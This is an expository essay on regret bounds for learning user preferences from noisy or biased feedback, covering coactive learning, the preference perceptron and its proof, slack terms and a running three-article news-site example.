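# Regret guarantees for learning preferences from biased or noisy human feedback

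## Utility, feedback and regret

Online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, studies programs that repeatedly make a decision and then learn from the result. A search engine ranks pages for a query, records which ones the user opens, and adjusts before the next query. A writing assistant drafts a paragraph, the user edits it, and the next draft should be closer to what the user wanted. The usual statistical model, which separates training from testing, fits such systems badly because they do both at once. Online learning theory also drops the assumption that the data come from a fixed distribution. In Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), an adversary may choose the data.

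Regret measures how much less value a user gets than the best available option would have given. A regret guarantee is a theorem that caps this loss under certain assumptions about the feedback. These assumptions matter especially when the feedback comes from people, who misclick, prefer whatever is at the top of the page, and stop correcting a draft once it is good enough. The central question is how much noise and bias the feedback can contain before the guarantee stops being useful.

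### One round, repeated

Each round t starts with a context xₜ, the information available to the learner (the program) before it acts, such as a query or a prompt. The learner presents an option yₜ, such as an article, a ranking or a draft. The user responds, the learner updates, and the next round begins. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), Shivaswamy and Joachims set out this protocol for users who respond by improving on what they get, and they extended it in *Coactive Learning* (2015). In one of their examples, a film service recommends one film, then records that the user browsed the collection and rented another. The rented film is probably better for that user than the recommended one, but there may be a still better film that the user never came across. They model the user as looking through a limited set of alternatives and choosing roughly the best.

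The theory assumes that a utility function U(x, y) underlies the user's responses and measures how good option y is for the user in context x. In this protocol, the learner never observes the utility itself. If the utilities of different options were unrelated, learning would be hopeless for options as numerous as rankings, since even ten search results have 3,628,800 possible orders. Linear models avoid this problem by describing each option in its context with a feature vector φ(x, y), a list of numbers, and assuming that utility is a weighted sum of those numbers, U(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). The learner knows the features but not the weights w. Learning about one option therefore also helps the learner estimate the utility of others with similar features.

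In a small example, a news site serves one reader and has three articles. Two features measure how topical and how thorough each article is. The reader's true weights on these features are (0.6, 0.8), so thoroughness counts somewhat more.

| Article | Features | Utility | Loss if the site presents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| C | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.12 | 0 |

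(Nobody wants the same article every morning, so it is better to think of A, B and C as three kinds of article that the site can fill afresh.)

### Regret and its growth

Write y⋆ₜ for the best option in round t. Regret after T rounds is the sum of the losses so far:

Regret(T) = Σ [U(xₜ, y⋆ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)], over t = 1, …, T.

Average regret is total regret divided by T. Shivaswamy and Joachims give bounds on the average, while most other papers give bounds on the total, so the same result can look different by a factor of T.

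Suppose the site presents A once, B twice, and C from the fourth round on. Its total regret reaches 0.52 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 1.16 and stays there. Its average regret per round is 0.116 after 10 rounds and about 0.001 after 1,000. A site that presents B in every round has a total regret of 320 after 1,000 rounds, and its average remains 0.32 however long it runs.

Many learners fall between these two. If regret grows like √T, it is 10 after 100 rounds, 100 after 10,000 and 1,000 after a million. The total rises without limit, but the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear, and *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) relies on the fact that sublinear regret lets the average converge to zero. Textbooks call such a learner "no-regret", a slightly misleading name because its total regret may be unbounded. Regret of order T leaves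 the average at some constant, which may be small. Sublinearity guarantees an advantage only in the long run. A learner that loses 0.02 in every round has lower total regret than the √T learner for the first 2,500 rounds.

Regret also needs a benchmark, the choice or policy that the learner's loss is compared with. Orabona mostly uses the best single choice in hindsight. In his opening example, a player guesses numbers between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss equal to the squared error. Guessing the average of the past numbers keeps the player's regret after T rounds below 4 + 4 ln T, about 59 after a million rounds, even if an adversary picks each number after seeing the guess. The coactive benchmark is the best option in each round separately. With linear utility, this is less demanding than it sounds, because one fixed rule (pick whatever maximizes w · φ) finds the best option in every context.

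The statistician Leonard Savage introduced regret in 1951 under the name "loss", and the mathematician John Milnor seems to have suggested the name "regret". Orabona reports that Savage disliked the new word, partly because it might suggest that "the loss necessarily becomes known". Savage's concern applies here because a learner that sees only clicks or corrections cannot compute its own regret, so a theorem is needed to bound it.

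Such theorems give either an upper or a lower bound on regret. An upper bound of O(√T) means that, for some constant c, regret is at most c√T once T is large enough. It usually applies to a particular algorithm. A lower bound of Ω(√T) means that regret is at least c√T for some positive c. It usually applies to the problem, so every learner will have at least that much regret for some user and some sequence of contexts. When the two bounds match, no other algorithm can improve the rate. For linear utility, Shivaswamy and Joachims proved matching bounds on average regret, which is O(1/√T) when the corrections are good enough and Ω(1/√T) for any algorithm in the worst case.

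The notation hides constants, and these can be enormous. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, studies a user who always responds with an exactly optimal option. With d features, expected regret is then O(√d) for any number of rounds, which matches the known lower bound. The constant in the theorem is 2²¹, about two million. No single round in that setting can cost more than 2, so a learner that makes every possible mistake has regret of at most 2T, and with two features the theorem improves on this trivial cap only after about 1.5 million rounds. Sakaue did not try to optimize the constant; the interest is in the rate. (Nor does a cap that is free of T contradict the Ω(1/√T) just mentioned, whose proof uses as many features as there are rounds.)

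### Four kinds of feedback

How fast regret can shrink depends on what comes back after each choice. Shivaswamy and Joachims compare four arrangements.

| Feedback | What the learner sees | In the article example |
|---|---|---|
| Full, or "experts" | The value of every option | Presents A, sees 0.6, 0.8 and 1.12 |
| Bandit | The value of the presented option | Presents A, sees 0.6 |
| Comparison, or "dueling bandits" | Which of two presented options is better | Presents A and B, sees that B wins |
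| Correction, or "coactive" | An improved option from the user | Presents A, the user responds with B |

The bandit setting is named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. One of the running examples in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) is a news site that shows a headline, sees whether the reader clicks, and learns nothing about the headlines it left out. The site therefore has to explore by showing options that may be worse, which adds to its regret. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) restates the best achievable regret rates over T rounds for K unrelated options with losses between 0 and 1, measured against the best fixed option: √(T ln K) with full feedback and √(KT) with bandit feedback. Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds with three options give a regret of 105 with full feedback and 173 with bandit feedback. With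 a thousand options, these rise to 263 and 3,162.

Neither arrangement suits people very well, because no reader will score every article and even one score per round is harder to give than it looks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods for training systems, including language models, on people's judgments. It points out that a rating of a single item has no reference point, so the person alone must keep the ratings consistent. Comparisons are generally easier to give and less subjective, but each one provides little information.

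Dueling bandits are the standard model for comparisons, and *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the many versions. In the basic version, which *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) also uses, the learner picks a pair of options and receives a binary answer, drawn at random with a probability that depends on the pair, so the better option can lose. Utility-based models add a link function, which turns the difference in utility between the two options into that probability.

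A correction from A to B shows that B is better than A, just as a comparison that B wins does. However, a dueling learner receives feedback only on pairs it selects, whereas a user making a correction can supply an option the learner has never tried. The learner's update can be very simple. The preference perceptron, the basic coactive algorithm, adds the difference between the two feature vectors to its current weights.

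### Noise, bias and partial feedback

Feedback can mislead in several ways, and they respond to quite different remedies.

Noise is error that averages out over many answers. Suppose the reader's mood randomly shifts each article rating up or down by about 0.3. One rating of each article is not enough to reliably rank B, at 0.8, and C, at 1.12. With 100 ratings of each, the mean is typically off by only 0.03, which is small enough to show the right order.

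Bias shifts ratings in a consistent direction. For example, if article A's headline always adds 0.6 to the reader's rating, A's ratings now average 1.2, above C's 1.12, and collecting more ratings only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. A learner that relies on these averages will keep presenting A forever and incur 0.52 of regret per round. If the headline had added only 0.3, A would have averaged 0.9 and C would still have had the highest average. A permanent bias therefore doesn't increase regret as long as the best option still has the highest average rating.

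Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for the paid raters whose judgments train language models. If raters' temporary states are independent across people and over time, and centered on a stable preference, their effect fades as labels accumulate. If strain persistently pushes judgments in one direction, averaging does not remove the bias, even when raters work independently. The paper presents this effect of strain as a hypothesis and does not measure whether it occurs. Other biases are well known. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists raters' preference for flattery and long answers, and the disproportionate influence of an answer's opening words.

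*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated errors in the human ratings used to train a model that combines several judges' scores. With random errors of about three points in 30% of the data, the model still explained more than half of the variation in ratings. Consistent shifts of up to two points did more harm, and compressing the rating scale did the most, with the model explaining less than 40% of the variation at 50% contamination. The amounts of corruption differ, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but consistent errors did more harm than random ones, as the averaging argument predicts.

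Partial feedback can be entirely truthful but reveals only some of what the learner needs to rank all the options. Suppose the site only ever presents A and B, and the reader correctly reports each time that B is better. These answers fit the true weights (0.6, 0.8), under which C is best. They also fit (0.1, 0.9), which gives A, B and C utilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, so B is best. More truthful answers about A and B cannot distinguish the two cases, and if the site settles on B, it loses 0.32 a round under the true weights. Alon and colleagues prove a general version for unrelated options: if no choice the learner can make ever reveals the loss of some option, worst-case regret is of order T. In this example, a few comparisons between B and C would show which is better, whereas more varied comparisons would not have fixed the problem with the headline.

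The meaning of "partial feedback" varies a little. Slivkins reserves the term for cases between bandit and full feedback, such as a shop that makes a sale and can infer that any lower price would have sold too. In the broader sense, bandit feedback, comparisons and corrections are all partial.

### Good choices from wrong weights

Regret measures the value lost through what the learner presents, so a learner can have zero regret and still be wrong about the user. In the example, C ranks first for any positive weights whose ratio is between 1:4 and 4:1. A learner with weights (3, 1) treats topicality as three times as important as thoroughness. This reader values thoroughness more, but the learner still presents C every time and incurs no regret. Scaling the learner's weights does not change its regret either, because (6, 8) and (0.6, 0.8) rank the options identically.

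In *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, by Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), a learner watches an expert's decisions and repeatedly revises its guess at the expert's objective. The learner's decisions are guaranteed to become essentially as good as the expert's on average, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√T, even if none of its guesses is the true objective. Sakaue's learner does not act on an estimate of the weights, but chooses among the options by comparing them in pairs.

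Wrong weights can begin to reduce the reader's utility when the options change. If C is missing one day, the learner with weights (3, 1) presents A even though B is available, and the reader loses 0.2. That loss counts toward regret, and a correction from the reader would move the weights in the right direction. A regret bound therefore covers such days if they occur, but it doesn't cover choices the learner never has to make.

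## Learning from corrections: the coactive learning bound

A reader who replaces article A with article B reveals a preference between those two but nothing about article C. Even with feedback this weak, average regret can fall to zero, and the proof takes only a few lines. Shivaswamy and Joachims call the setting coactive learning because the user and the program share a goal that neither can reach alone. *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2011) gave the first version of the theorem, and their 2012 and 2015 papers added the lower bound and most of the variants.

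### How good a correction has to be

If a user improves every draft by a hair, the learner has very little to go on. The theory therefore compares what a correction gains with what there was to gain. Write ȳₜ for the option that the user returns in round t. The gain is U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ). The largest possible gain is U(xₜ, y⋆ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ), which is also the learner's regret in that round. Feedback is strictly α-informative (α is the Greek letter alpha) if there is a fixed α, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that in every round

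U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ) ≥ α [U(xₜ, y⋆ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)].

In the three-article example, a reader who moves from A to B gains 0.2 out of a possible 0.52, or 5/13. Moving from B to C achieves the full possible gain. If those are the only corrections, the feedback is strictly α-informative for α = 5/13 and any smaller α. When the best option is already on the screen, the condition requires only that the user not replace it with something worse.

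Real users will sometimes break any such rule. The slack ξₜ is the amount by which a correction falls short of the condition:

U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ) = α [U(xₜ, y⋆ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)] − ξₜ.

Take α = 0.5 and a reader who sees B and clicks on A by mistake. The condition required a gain of 0.16, the reader lost 0.2, and the slack is 0.36. Some value of ξₜ always makes the equation true, so this version can describe any feedback whatever. (The 2012 paper allows only slacks of zero or more, while the 2015 paper also gives a negative slack to a correction that beats the requirement.)

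A weaker condition, expected α-informative feedback, applies the same requirement on average over the user's possible responses to the option shown. Suppose the reader is shown B, returns C four times out of five, and slips to A otherwise. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.32 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.216, about two-thirds of the possible 0.32, so the condition still holds despite the occasional slip. The condition is harder to meet when C is shown, because no response can raise utility to offset a slip. A reader who slips to A one time in five then produces an expected slack of 0.104 in every such round.

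### The preference perceptron

From here on, w⋆ stands for the user's true weights and wₜ for the learner's weights at the start of round t. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Set all weights to zero: w₁ = 0.
2. In round t, observe the context xₜ.
3. Present the option yₜ with the highest score wₜ · φ(xₜ, y).
4. Receive the user's option ȳₜ.
5. Set wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ), and return to step 2.

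Step 5 raises the weight of each feature the correction has more of and lowers the weight of each feature it has less of. If the user keeps what the learner presented, the weights don't change. The perceptron, a classic algorithm for sorting examples into categories, makes a similar update but requires the right answer each time, while this algorithm requires only a better one.

The algorithm does not use α, the slacks or the number of rounds, which appear only in the analysis. It always presents the option it currently estimates to be best, and the user's corrections supply the alternatives, so it does not explore as a bandit learner does.

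### The theorem and its proof

Let ‖v‖ be the ordinary length of a vector v, and let R be a number that the length of no feature vector exceeds. For any α between 0 and 1 (zero excluded), with the slacks calculated for that α, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

Average regret ≤ (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT) + 2R‖w⋆‖ / (α√T).

With strictly α-informative feedback the slack term adds nothing, and average regret is O(1/√T).

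The proof tracks the length of the learner's weight vector and the vector's inner product with the true weights. The length can grow only slowly, and each correction increases the inner product by exactly the user's gain. The inner product cannot outgrow the length, so the user's gains must be small on average, and a user who finds little to improve must already be getting nearly the best results.

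Write Δₜ = φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ) for the update in round t.

**The length.** Multiplying out the update gives

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + 2wₜ · Δₜ + ‖Δₜ‖².

Two vectors of length at most R differ by a vector of length at most 2R, so the last term is at most 4R². The cross term is zero or negative because yₜ maximizes the score under wₜ and the user's option ȳₜ therefore cannot score higher, whatever its true utility. The squared length thus grows by at most 4R² a round, and after T rounds ‖w_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R√T. Without a bound on the cross term, T updates could all point the same way and add up to a length of 2RT, which would leave the average regret at a constant.

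Utility is linear, so w⋆ · Δₜ is the user's true gain in round t. The learner's weights w_{T+1} are the sum of all the updates Δₜ, so w⋆ · w_{T+1} is the sum of all the true gains. The learner cannot calculate the gains or their sum.

**Putting them together.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Hence

Sum of true gains = w⋆ · w_{T+1} ≤ ‖w⋆‖ ‖w_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R‖w⋆‖√T.

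The sum of true gains also equals α Regret(T) − (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T), by the definition of slack. Substituting this and dividing by αT gives the theorem.

The proof does not use probability, so an adversary can choose a different context in every round. For expected α-informative feedback, the same steps apply with expectations taken on both sides, and Jensen's inequality turns a bound on the average squared length into a bound on the average length. The result bounds expected regret, with expected slacks in place of the actual ones. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applies this argument to people correcting a robot's planned movements, using a score that combines two sets of weights.

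### The three articles again

Suppose the news site starts with every weight at zero. All three articles then score zero, and the site happens to break the tie in favor of A.

| Round | Weights | Scores of A, B, C | Site presents | Reader returns | Gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | A | B | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1, 1, 0 | B | C | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.8) | −0.2, 0.8, 0.48 | B | C | 0.32 | 0.32 |
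| 4 onward | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.96 | C | C | 0 | 0 |

The first correction overshoots, leaving topicality with a weight of −1 even though the reader likes topical articles. The site needs two identical corrections from B to C to fix this. The final weights wrongly treat the two features as equally important to this reader, but they still put C first, so total regret stops growing at 1.16.

The theorem allows far more regret. Here R is the length of C's feature vector, 1.13, while ‖w⋆‖ = 1 and α = 5/13, so the cap on total regret is 5.88√T, which is 19 after 10 rounds and 186 after 1,000. No round can add more than 0.52 to this reader's regret, so for the first 128 rounds the theorem's cap is no tighter than 0.52 times the number of rounds.

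Most of the looseness comes from the bound on the weight vector's length. That bound allows for an update of length 2.26 in every round, while the actual updates had lengths 1.41, 0.82 and 0.82 and then stopped. It also ignores the negative cross terms, which reduced the squared length by 2.0 in round 2 and 0.64 in round 3. After 1,000 rounds it allows for a weight vector about 72 long, while the actual length is 0.849. The true gains sum to 0.84, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step is nearly exact. A smaller part of the looseness comes from using the worst correction to set α for all of them. With α = 1 and a slack of 0.32 for the first correction, the cap at 1,000 rounds drops from 186 to 72.

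The example is also too easy to show why the perceptron is useful. A site that repeated the reader's last choice would present A, then B, then C, for a total regret of 0.84, which is less than the perceptron's. Shivaswamy and Joachims call it trivial to do better than their bound when there are finitely many contexts and the feedback is strictly α-informative. The theorem still holds when the articles are new each day and repeating the last choice is useless.

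### Why 1/√T cannot be improved in general

To show that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate, Shivaswamy and Joachims construct a problem in which nothing the learner finds out in one round helps in any other. There are T rounds and T features, and round t involves only feature t, which the learner sets to +1 or −1. An adversary gives feature t a true weight of size 1/√T, with the sign that makes the learner's choice wrong. It can do this because earlier rounds contain no information about feature t. The user always responds with the other option, which is the best one, so α = 1 and there is no slack.

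Each round adds 2/√T to the regret. With 100 rounds that is 0.2 a round and 20 in total, and with 10,000 rounds it is 0.02 a round and 200 in total. In this problem R = 1 and ‖w⋆‖ = 1, so the theorem bounds total regret by 2√T, which is exactly the learner's total. Even the bound's constant therefore cannot be improved here, though the bound was very loose in the example with three articles. A learner that picks at random does only a little better, since an adversary that also sets the signs by coin flips still causes half as much regret on average.

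The average regret falls as T grows only because the true weight vector has length 1, spread over more and more features, so each feature matters less. In 2015 Shivaswamy and Joachims left open whether better algorithms exist when the number of features is fixed.

### What the assumptions do

The product w⋆ · w_{T+1} equals the sum of the gains because utility is linear in the features. Suppose the reader also likes humor and the site has no feature for it. A swap to a funnier article then changes the weights in ways unrelated to the reason for the swap. The theorem still holds, because the slack can cover any gap between the true gain and the part that the features account for, but the first term of the bound may then be large. The learner also uses the features both to choose an option and to update the weights, so it must be able to calculate them for anything the user might return.

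The bound R on feature lengths keeps one correction from swamping all the earlier ones. The perceptron does not need to know its value.

The cross term is at most zero because the learner presents its top-scoring option. Finding that option takes little compute for a ranking, since the learner only has to sort the pages by score, but it may be infeasible in planning problems such as finding the shortest tour of many cities. If the learner's option falls short of its own top score by at most a fixed amount ε, the squared length of the weight vector grows by at most 4R² + 2ε a round, and average regret still shrinks at the 1/√T rate, with a larger constant. A guarantee of coming within, say, 5% of the top score is less useful because scores grow along with the weights. The permitted error then grows too, and the proof no longer shows that average regret goes to zero.

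*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) replaces the exact maximizer with a solution that a planner can find, one that no single edit available to the user would improve under the learner's weights. The user then makes a series of edits, each worth at least κ, and stops when no such edit remains. If the learner scores the user's final version above its own, it can go back to an earlier version in the series that it scores lower, which restores the sign of the cross term.

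Their bounds limit the user's effort instead of regret. The average number of edits per round is at most 2R‖w⋆‖/(κ√T), by the same three steps as before. If the learner multiplies each update by the number of edits the user made, the total number of edits is at most 4R²‖w⋆‖²/κ², however long the process runs. This is compatible with the lower bound because no edit in that construction is worth more than 2/√T, so κ can be no larger and the bound on total edits comes to T, one per round. The weakness of counting edits is that a user may stop when no small edit can improve the plan, even if it is much worse than the best plan.

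*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) shows that algorithms that always present the top-scoring option can become unstable when the feedback is very noisy and biased. It proposes presenting slightly perturbed rankings instead, and proves a separate bound on the average regret of that method.

### Batches and sparse weights

A busy service may not be able to update after every click. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that if the perceptron saves up its corrections and updates once every k rounds, the second term of the bound becomes

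2R‖w⋆‖√k / (α√T).

The cross terms are never positive, because the learner uses the same weights for the whole batch and presents the top-scoring option in each round. But the combined update can be up to 2Rk long, so over T/k batches the squared length of the weight vector can reach 4R²k² × T/k = 4R²kT. Updating every 100 rounds therefore makes this part of the bound ten times larger, and the learner needs 100 times as many rounds to bring it back down.

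Another variant multiplies the weights by a factor at each update instead of adding to them. It requires true weights that are non-negative and sum to one, and the learner must know T and the largest feature value S in advance. The leading term of its bound is 2S ln(d)/(α√T), where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features between −1 and 1, a feature vector can have a Euclidean norm of 100. If the user cares about only one feature, the perceptron's bound is then 200/(α√T), compared with about 18/(α√T) for the multiplicative variant. If the user cares about all of them equally, the perceptron has the better bound, 2/(α√T), because ‖w⋆‖ is 0.01.

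### Faster rates

Regret so far has been proportional to the utility shortfall, so a shortfall of 0.2 is twice as bad as one of 0.1. Shivaswamy and Joachims also allow other loss functions of each round's shortfall, and define regret as the learner's average loss minus the loss at zero shortfall. For any convex loss that never decreases as the shortfall grows and whose slope is at most a constant G, a perceptron with shrinking steps achieves O(1/√T) regret under strictly α-informative feedback. After each update, the perceptron must project its weights back into a bounded set that contains w⋆.

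The rate improves to O(log(T)/T) if the loss is λ-strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least λ everywhere, as with a squared loss. The leading term is G²d ln(T)/(2αλT). Between a thousand and a million rounds, ln(T)/T falls by a factor of 500, compared with 32 for 1/√T. As in the previous case, w⋆ must lie in a known bounded set and the feedback must be strictly α-informative. If the feedback is not, slack terms return, with negative slacks clipped to zero. The algorithm, a second-order perceptron, uses a d × d matrix of past updates to take small steps in directions that the user has corrected often and large steps in new ones. Projecting the weights back into the bounded set takes on the order of d³ operations per round.

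Plain utility regret is linear, so it has no curvature and this theorem does not cover it. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) gets a logarithmic rate for plain regret from a similar update. Rescaling the weights does not change the ranking of the options, so the algorithm does not need to keep the weights in a bounded set and can skip the computationally demanding projection step. In its simplest form, the algorithm adds up the updates Δₜ as the perceptron does, then multiplies the sum by the inverse of a matrix Aₜ, which is the identity matrix plus the sum of ΔₛΔₛᵀ over past rounds s.

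The proof again rests on the sign of the cross term and on Cauchy–Schwarz, this time with lengths measured through the matrix. If S_T is the sum of the user's true gains, it gives

S_T² ≤ (‖w⋆‖² + sum of squared gains) × H,

where H grows like d ln T. If no gain is negative and none exceeds B, the sum of squared gains is at most B × S_T. The total then appears on both sides, and solving for it gives S_T ≤ BH + ‖w⋆‖√H. A learner that makes few costly mistakes thus gets a tighter bound on its mistakes, which the perceptron's proof has no way to exploit.

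Sakaue derives this for a user who always returns the best option, but the derivation requires only that gains lie between 0 and B, which strictly α-informative corrections also satisfy. Dividing by α gives a total regret of O(d log(T)/α). On the three articles, the method presents article C from the third round, when C scores 0.475 and article B scores 0.465. Its total regret is 0.84.

*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) removes the logarithm as well. It extends a technique that Gupta and colleagues introduced earlier the same year, in which the learner removes an old update's contribution to the matrix once the weights have moved far enough from their values at the time of that update. Feedback enlarges the bound only when it points away from the true weights, which a correction that improves on the learner's option never does. For feature vectors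 and true weights of length at most 1, the simplest version of the algorithm works out to a total regret of at most 40√d/α (with √d rounded up), for any number of rounds. With two features and perfect corrections, this bound is 80, which falls below the trivial cap of 2 per round after 40 rounds. The theorem with the constant of two million needed about 1.5 million rounds to fall below that cap.

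This settles the question that Shivaswamy and Joachims left open, at least for strictly α-informative feedback. In the lower-bound construction with d features, any deterministic learner loses a total of 2√d in the first d rounds, and no problem with d features can force a loss of a higher order than that, however many rounds it lasts. The loss must keep growing as √T, as in the original theorem, only when the number of features is unlimited. Many systems effectively have unlimited features. Under the same normalization, the perceptron's bound is 2√T/α, which is smaller than the bound based on d until T reaches about 400d, or 400 million rounds for a system with a million features.

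## What the slack term measures

Unlike the guarantees of constant and logarithmic regret, the preference perceptron's theorem does not require every correction to meet the α-informative condition. It holds for a reader who clicks at random, and even for one who always picks the worst article on the site, because the slack term, (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T)/(αT), increases to cover any shortfall in their feedback. The strength of the guarantee for a given user therefore depends mostly on the size of that term.

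In any round, slack equals α times the possible improvement minus the actual improvement.

### One click, many slacks

The same click can have very different slacks. As Shivaswamy and Joachims mention in a footnote, the value depends on α and on how utility is defined. Here are four possible corrections of the three articles, with (0.6, 0.8) as the true weights.

| Correction | Possible improvement | Actual improvement | Slack at α = 1 | Slack at α = 0.5 | Slack at α = 0.1 |
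|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.06 | −0.148 |
| B to C | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.288 |
| B to A | 0.32 | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.232 |
| C to A | 0 | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

With a low enough α, a modest correction such as A to B has no slack, but the bound divides every slack by α, so the remaining errors add more to it. The move from C to A has a slack of 0.52 at every α, because C was already the best option. This adds 0.52 to the cap on total regret at α = 1 and 5.2 at α = 0.1.

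At α = 1, the slack is the utility the user gave up by returning ȳₜ instead of the best option. At a lower α, it is that shortfall minus (1 − α) times the possible improvement. The subtracted amount is the part of the shortfall that goes with a poor starting point, and it would shrink as the site's suggestions improved.

The choice of weights matters even more. If the reader cares only about topicality, the true weights are (1, 0) and the three articles are worth 1, 0 and 0.8. The move from C to A, one of the worst errors in the table, becomes a perfect correction with no slack at α = 1. Shivaswamy and Joachims state their theorem for any α and any w⋆, provided the slacks are calculated from the same α and w⋆. Each set of weights gives a valid bound on the regret under those weights, but the theorem does not determine which set describes the reader.

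A preference that the program has no feature for can also look like an error. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) studies users who discover what they care about as they go. A traveler might add a museum to a proposed trip and then explain that indoor activities are better in winter, and the program adds a feature for that. The paper's regret bound has a term besides the slack for the part of each true gain that comes from features the program does not have yet.

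Suppose the reader also likes humor, with a weight of 0.7, and today's article A is funny. Then A is worth 1.3, and moving from C to A gains 0.18. On the two features visible to the site, the same move loses 0.52. If slack is measured against the reader's full utility, the click has no slack at α = 1, but the missing feature adds 0.70 to the bound. If it is measured against the visible features alone, the slack is 0.52.

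Teso and colleagues have their program prompt the user for an explanation when no set of weights can rank all the collected pairs correctly. A mistake by the user can also trigger the prompt, so a noisy user might see it in every round, although this did not happen in their experiments. They also tried estimating whether an inconsistency came from noise or from a missing feature, but saw no improvement.

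### Three definitions of slack

The definition of the slack changed twice. In 2011, Shivaswamy and Joachims set the actual improvement equal to α times the possible improvement minus the slack, and required the slack to be zero or more. This excludes corrections that achieve more than α times the possible improvement, such as the move from B to C at α = 0.5, which would need a slack of −0.16. In 2012, they replaced the equation with an inequality, so the actual improvement only had to be at least α times the possible improvement minus the slack. This version allows any correction, and those that achieve more than α times the possible improvement have a slack of zero. In 2015, they went back to an equation and allowed negative slacks. The three versions agree at α = 1, since the actual improvement can't exceed the possible improvement.

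The sign makes a practical difference at lower values of α. For example, a reader might see article B five times, returning C four times and A once by mistake. With α = 0.5, the signed slacks used in the 2015 definition average −0.056. Dividing this by α gives the effect on the bound, which falls by 0.112 on average. The 2012 definition counts the four good corrections as zero, so the average slack is 0.072 and the bound rises by 0.144.

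Good corrections can offset bad ones only up to a limit. A correction can beat the requirement by at most (1 − α) times the possible improvement, so the available surplus shrinks as the site gets better. Errors the reader makes when the best option is on the screen don't shrink in this way.

### What remains when the definition goes back in

The last step of the theorem's proof used the fact that the slacks add up to α Regret(T) minus the sum of the user's true gains. Substituting this sum into the theorem undoes that step. The regret cancels, which leaves

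Sum of true gains ≤ 2R‖w⋆‖√T.

This inequality contains neither α nor the best option. If R‖w⋆‖ = 1, a user can gain at most 200 over 10,000 rounds by correcting the perceptron, or 0.02 per round. This limit holds for every user, so the theorem can cover feedback of any quality. A user whose corrections are worse than the suggestions has negative gains, which are below 200. A user who never corrects anything gains zero, and the theorem reduces to 0 ≤ 200 however bad the site's suggestions are.

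The substitution also shows what α does to the bound. For signed slacks, the bound on average regret equals

(actual average regret) + (2R‖w⋆‖√T − sum of true gains) / (αT).

The second term is never negative, so in hindsight α = 1 always gives the lowest bound, as it did for the three articles. But calculating the bound at α = 1 requires knowing how far every correction fell short of the best option, and when a user makes only modest improvements, much of that shortfall comes from the site's own poor suggestions. A lower α is useful in advance, when one is willing to assume only that users recover some fraction of the available improvement.

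Sakaue works directly with the split at α = 1, where regret is the sum of the user's gains and D_T, the total utility by which the user's choices fell short of the best. With d features, true weights of length at most 1 and option sets of bounded size, Sakaue's algorithm bounds the gains by O(√d + d^(1/4)√D_T) without requiring D_T as an input. For a perfect user, D_T is zero and the bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds. For a user who loses a fixed amount of utility in every round, D_T is proportional to T, so the bound grows like √T, as the perceptron's does. The algorithm limits only the gains, so D_T still counts toward regret in full.

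### Is the theorem empty?

One objection is that a bound that holds for any feedback cannot be very informative. The slack includes the possible improvement, which is the round's regret, so the theorem bounds regret by a quantity that includes regret.

A more general version of the theorem gives this some support. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley et al., 2024) considers a language model that writes a draft and learns from the user's edits. The paper bounds average regret by the average slack plus the average loss of the component that learns to rank pairs of texts, both divided by α. When this component ranks the draft above the edited text, its loss is the true utility of the edited text minus that of the draft. The draft is always the text it scores highest, so its loss in every round equals the user's gain from the edit. If the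 slack is defined by an equation, the bound becomes an identity in which average regret equals average slack plus average gain, divided by α, and this holds even for a program that learns nothing.

The general theorem is informative only with a separate proof that the gains stay small. For the linear perceptron, Tucker and colleagues recover the familiar bound 2R‖w⋆‖√T. They do not expect a similar formula for deep networks, and use the theorem to guide the learner's design.

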